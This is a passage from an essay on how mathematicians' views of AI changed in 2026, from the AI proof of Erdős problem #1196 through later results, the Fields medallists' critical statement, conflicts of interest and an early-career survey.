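Castelvecchi writes that #1196, unlike other AI solutions, used a strategy that "surprised specialists". He names only one long-standing specialist in primitive sets, Lichtman, and quotes his X post comparing the strategy to a new chess opening. Castelvecchi says that AI systems still mostly rehash techniques from the literature, but that in cases such as #1196 mathematicians "have started to spot glimpses of original 'thought'".

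That sentence is the reporter's summary. The first person he quotes in support of it is Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, which made the model. Bubeck called the progress "incredible" and said that a year earlier, people had thought there might be "some fundamental obstruction" that would stop language models from ever going beyond their training data. Nature's online headline for the feature, *‘It is incredible’*, comes from the same remark.

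Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was more restrained, calling the result "reasonably interesting", which he didn't think was true of the other recent AI solutions to Erdős problems. He was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved so far and critical of the hype, but he thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. The systems have more mathematical knowledge than any person, reason well and never get tired or demotivated, so Litt was puzzled that they weren't already making big discoveries. He said it was unclear whether human mathematicians have some "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative.

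The other people in the feature spoke about AI in mathematics generally, so their remarks don't show what they thought of #1196:

- Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, hoped that AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal by about 2030.
- Mark Sellke of OpenAI expected people to go on choosing which problems to study "for a while".
- Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University did not "even dare to think" about where the field would be in five years.
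- Lauren Williams of Harvard University worried about convincing but wrong AI-generated papers, which take referees a long time to check.
- Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena, so people need to stay involved. "We don't want AI just outputting stuff," he said.

Part of the feature was out of date when the issue appeared. Castelvecchi wrote that current models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most, and Luong thought Google's internal models might soon reach ten, but the unit distance disproof was 18 pages long.

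### Mathematicians who had already changed their minds

Litt's biggest change of mind came before #1196. In March 2025 he bet a colleague that AI would not write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030, and put the chance that it would at 25%. A year later, about a month before Price's prompt, New Scientist reported that he had written on his blog, "I now expect to lose this bet."

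Avigad had also concluded by then that AI could prove research-level theorems. His essay dated 3 March cited recent developments as evidence and urged mathematicians to prepare for the disruption (Avigad, 2026). He directs a US institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, so he had followed these tools more closely than most of his colleagues.

Quanta Magazine announced on 13 April, the day of Price's prompt, that the AI revolution in mathematics had arrived. Tao told the magazine that 2025 was the year AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". Litt thought AI was changing mathematics even by solving easy problems.

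Opinion of AI had changed quickly over the winter. Thirty mathematicians interviewed for *The Social Proof*, published in December 2025, described modest uses of AI: searching the literature, drafting text and code, and occasionally proving a technical lemma. The interviewer concluded that in the near future AI would provide better tools for search and understanding, not an "ultimate prover".

One reason for the change was First Proof, a test that began in early February. Specialists set questions they had answered in unpublished work, so no model could find the solutions in print. Anyone could submit AI-generated answers. Castelvecchi reports that only one answer was verified in Lean and that it was still unclear whether some others were correct. But according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, some experts saw this first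 round as a pivotal moment. By then, the best public models were proving minor theorems that working mathematicians could use.

### Whose opinion did #1196 change?

Lichtman's change from scepticism to delight is the best-known in this case, but he had doubted whether one claimed proof was correct. He already took AI seriously enough that he had asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the problem, so his reaction doesn't show that he had underestimated AI.

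Bloom is more likely to have changed his view. In January he doubted that AI would soon have ideas that people couldn't, but in April, according to Lichtman, he suggested that the proof of #1196 was perhaps AI's first Book Proof. That is much higher praise than he had given any earlier AI solution, though he doesn't seem to have said publicly that this proof changed his mind.

Bloom's later comments were still qualified. In late May he told Physics World that AI did much better in some areas of mathematics than others, and that as far as he knew it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a highly abstract field. He also suggested that the time and attention needed to prove theorems might have been a bottleneck, and that removing it could make mathematics more like particle physics, where researchers automate data collection.

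Tao was positive about #1196 but cautious about what it meant. He told Scientific American, "We have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy," and called the result "a nice achievement". By July he had seen much more impressive results, but Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that most of the evidence for AI's mathematical abilities had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions".

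On Reddit's mathematics forum, Zelinsky gave four reasons why #1196 was different. Those reasons explain why a mathematician might take this solution more seriously, but a favourable view of one result is weaker evidence of a changed view of AI than a person saying they had been wrong about it.

Journalists often described a broader reaction. The BBC's More or Less called #1196 the first AI solution "to raise eyebrows within the mathematical community". heise online wrote that mathematicians saw "a new quality" in it, but that experts still disagreed about whether AI could make real breakthroughs. As late as September, BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* reported that experts had been surprised and very interested. These reports agree, but they are summaries by reporters who had spoken mainly to people connected with the proof.

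Some people disliked the use of AI on Erdős problems even if they accepted that the proof was correct. One participant in an online discussion found it "really disheartening" and saw the problems as small conjectures through which people could enter serious number theory and earn a little money and fame.

Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he said. Stopping is stronger evidence of a changed view than praising a proof, but Alon was talking about AI solutions in general, not #1196 specifically.

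### Conflicts of interest

Several of the people whose comments shaped the coverage had connections with AI companies:

| Person | Part in the case | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Bubeck | Commented in *Nature* | Works at OpenAI |
| Boris Alexeev | Co-wrote the paper | Works at OpenAI |
| Kevin Barreto | Recognised the result's importance and co-wrote the paper | Said in April that he would soon join OpenAI |
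| Jared Lichtman | Confirmed the proof and co-wrote the paper | Involved with Math Inc. |
| Terence Tao | Analysed the proof and co-wrote the paper | Appeared in an OpenAI promotional video |

A participant in an online discussion pointed out that Math Inc. also partners with Tao, and linked to a fellowship programme and a conversation with him on the company's website. The participant thought that Lichtman and Tao had "massive conflicts of interest" and that an ethics commission should perhaps investigate. When someone else asked what the conflict was, the reply was that research integrity could suffer if mathematicians exaggerated what AI had done, even in small ways such as calling a proof "from The Book".

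These connections don't cast doubt on the theorem. Barreto used Math Inc.'s software to produce the Lean proof, but Lean's check doesn't depend on who supplied the proof. The connections matter more for judgements that a computer can't check, such as how elegant and original the proof is and whether the method will be useful elsewhere.

Some of the favourable judgements come from people with nothing to gain. Litt and Zelinsky had no part in the paper, and both thought #1196 was different from what had come before. Their praise was milder than Lichtman's.

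Mathematicians who join AI companies aren't always optimistic about their profession's future, either. On 23 July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said that AI would "very shortly" become far better than people at what professional mathematicians do. He was pessimistic about the profession's future and wanted his colleagues to face that possibility.

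### Larger results soon followed

#1196 had competition even before the unit distance disproof. On 8 May, Timothy Gowers reported that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had improved a known bound in additive combinatorics, and that it had taken 17 minutes to find its first construction. Anyone who became more impressed with AI that spring could have been reacting to several results at once.

Mathematicians then made stronger statements about the unit distance disproof. *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians* (Lee, 2026) quotes Litt calling the disproof "the first result produced autonomously by an AI" that he found interesting in itself. Only weeks earlier, he had described #1196 as "reasonably interesting". He may have meant that #1196 interested him mainly for what it showed about AI, but either way he ranked it lower.

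The number theorist Arul Shankar, also at Toronto, said the disproof showed that AI models could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. OpenAI chose to publish this quotation in its announcement, and Physics World took it from there.

By July, #1196 had largely dropped out of the discussion. Understanding AI's reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The resulting article cites the unit distance problem, Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the ten results from OpenAI's Astra as recent AI successes, but doesn't mention #1196.

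Many of those mathematicians were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, another of the new Fields medallists, expected people to come up with theories and ideas while AI handled technical details. Deng said mathematicians would change what they counted as a technical detail as AI improved. Avigad said his colleagues felt less threatened by AI used as a search engine than by AI that proved theorems itself.

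### The September statement

Over the summer, the debate moved from what AI could do to what mathematics is for. Howlett reports in *The summer AI ate math* that Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" in a lecture at the July congress. Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. Tao argued that these goals used to support one another, because people who solved a hard problem usually learned something and shared it. AI makes it possible to achieve one goal at the expense of the others.

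Understanding AI illustrates the danger with a case from long before AI. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. He was less successful at explaining the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the area. Thurston concluded that people want personal understanding as well as answers.

Some of this concern was older than #1196. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared on 2 June but grew out of a conference in September 2025. It lists values that mathematicians want to preserve and the ways AI threatens them.

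On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Deng and Maynard, released a joint statement, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

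The medallists mainly object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. They argue that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground", and that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

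The statement doesn't mention #1196, and most of these criticisms don't apply to it, because several experts spent three weeks digesting that one short proof. They could not have given the same attention to hundreds of AI proofs.

Tao's attitude had clearly changed before the statement. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in OpenAI's promotional video only a few months earlier. In September he wrote on his blog with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". He said the situation had become markedly worse because companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". He was objecting to the companies' priorities and had not become less impressed by the models.

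More than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but Gowers published a post explaining why he hadn't. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

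### What early-career mathematicians said

The largest set of answers from this period comes from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published answers from 268 of them at nearly 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives more of the figures:

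| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed? | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Has AI changed your motivation to do research? | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Will AI affect your chance of a tenure-track job? | 76% harder to get | 7% easier to get |
| Do you enjoy using AI for research? | 55% no | 31% yes |

These answers can't show the effect of #1196. The first question covered only the period since mid-July, which began three months after Price's prompt. Brandenberger and colleagues' list of the events that led them to run the survey starts with the unit distance disproof in May and doesn't include #1196.

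The survey also didn't use a random sample. It spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal "temperature check" and warn against generalizing from it about what mathematicians believe.

Some respondents described worries that #1196 had raised on a small scale. One feared that many of their earlier papers, which had taken countless hours, could now be "one-shotted", meaning a model could produce the result from a single prompt. Another thought that mathematics used to consist of solving and explaining, and that people might soon be left with only the explaining. When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people chose "very unhappy" and six chose "very happy". Lichtman was in that position in April and was delighted.

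Mathematicians have since made other attempts to collect opinions. In October, Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) invited public answers to questions about AI and each person's position in the profession, though Hagen said it wouldn't be a rigorous survey. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared an anonymous poll on Mastodon that was open only to people who had published in a mathematics journal in the past five years. Almost all the answers to the early-career survey arrived before OpenAI released its hundreds of new results on 6 October, and Brandenberger and colleagues note that the release may have changed many people's views.
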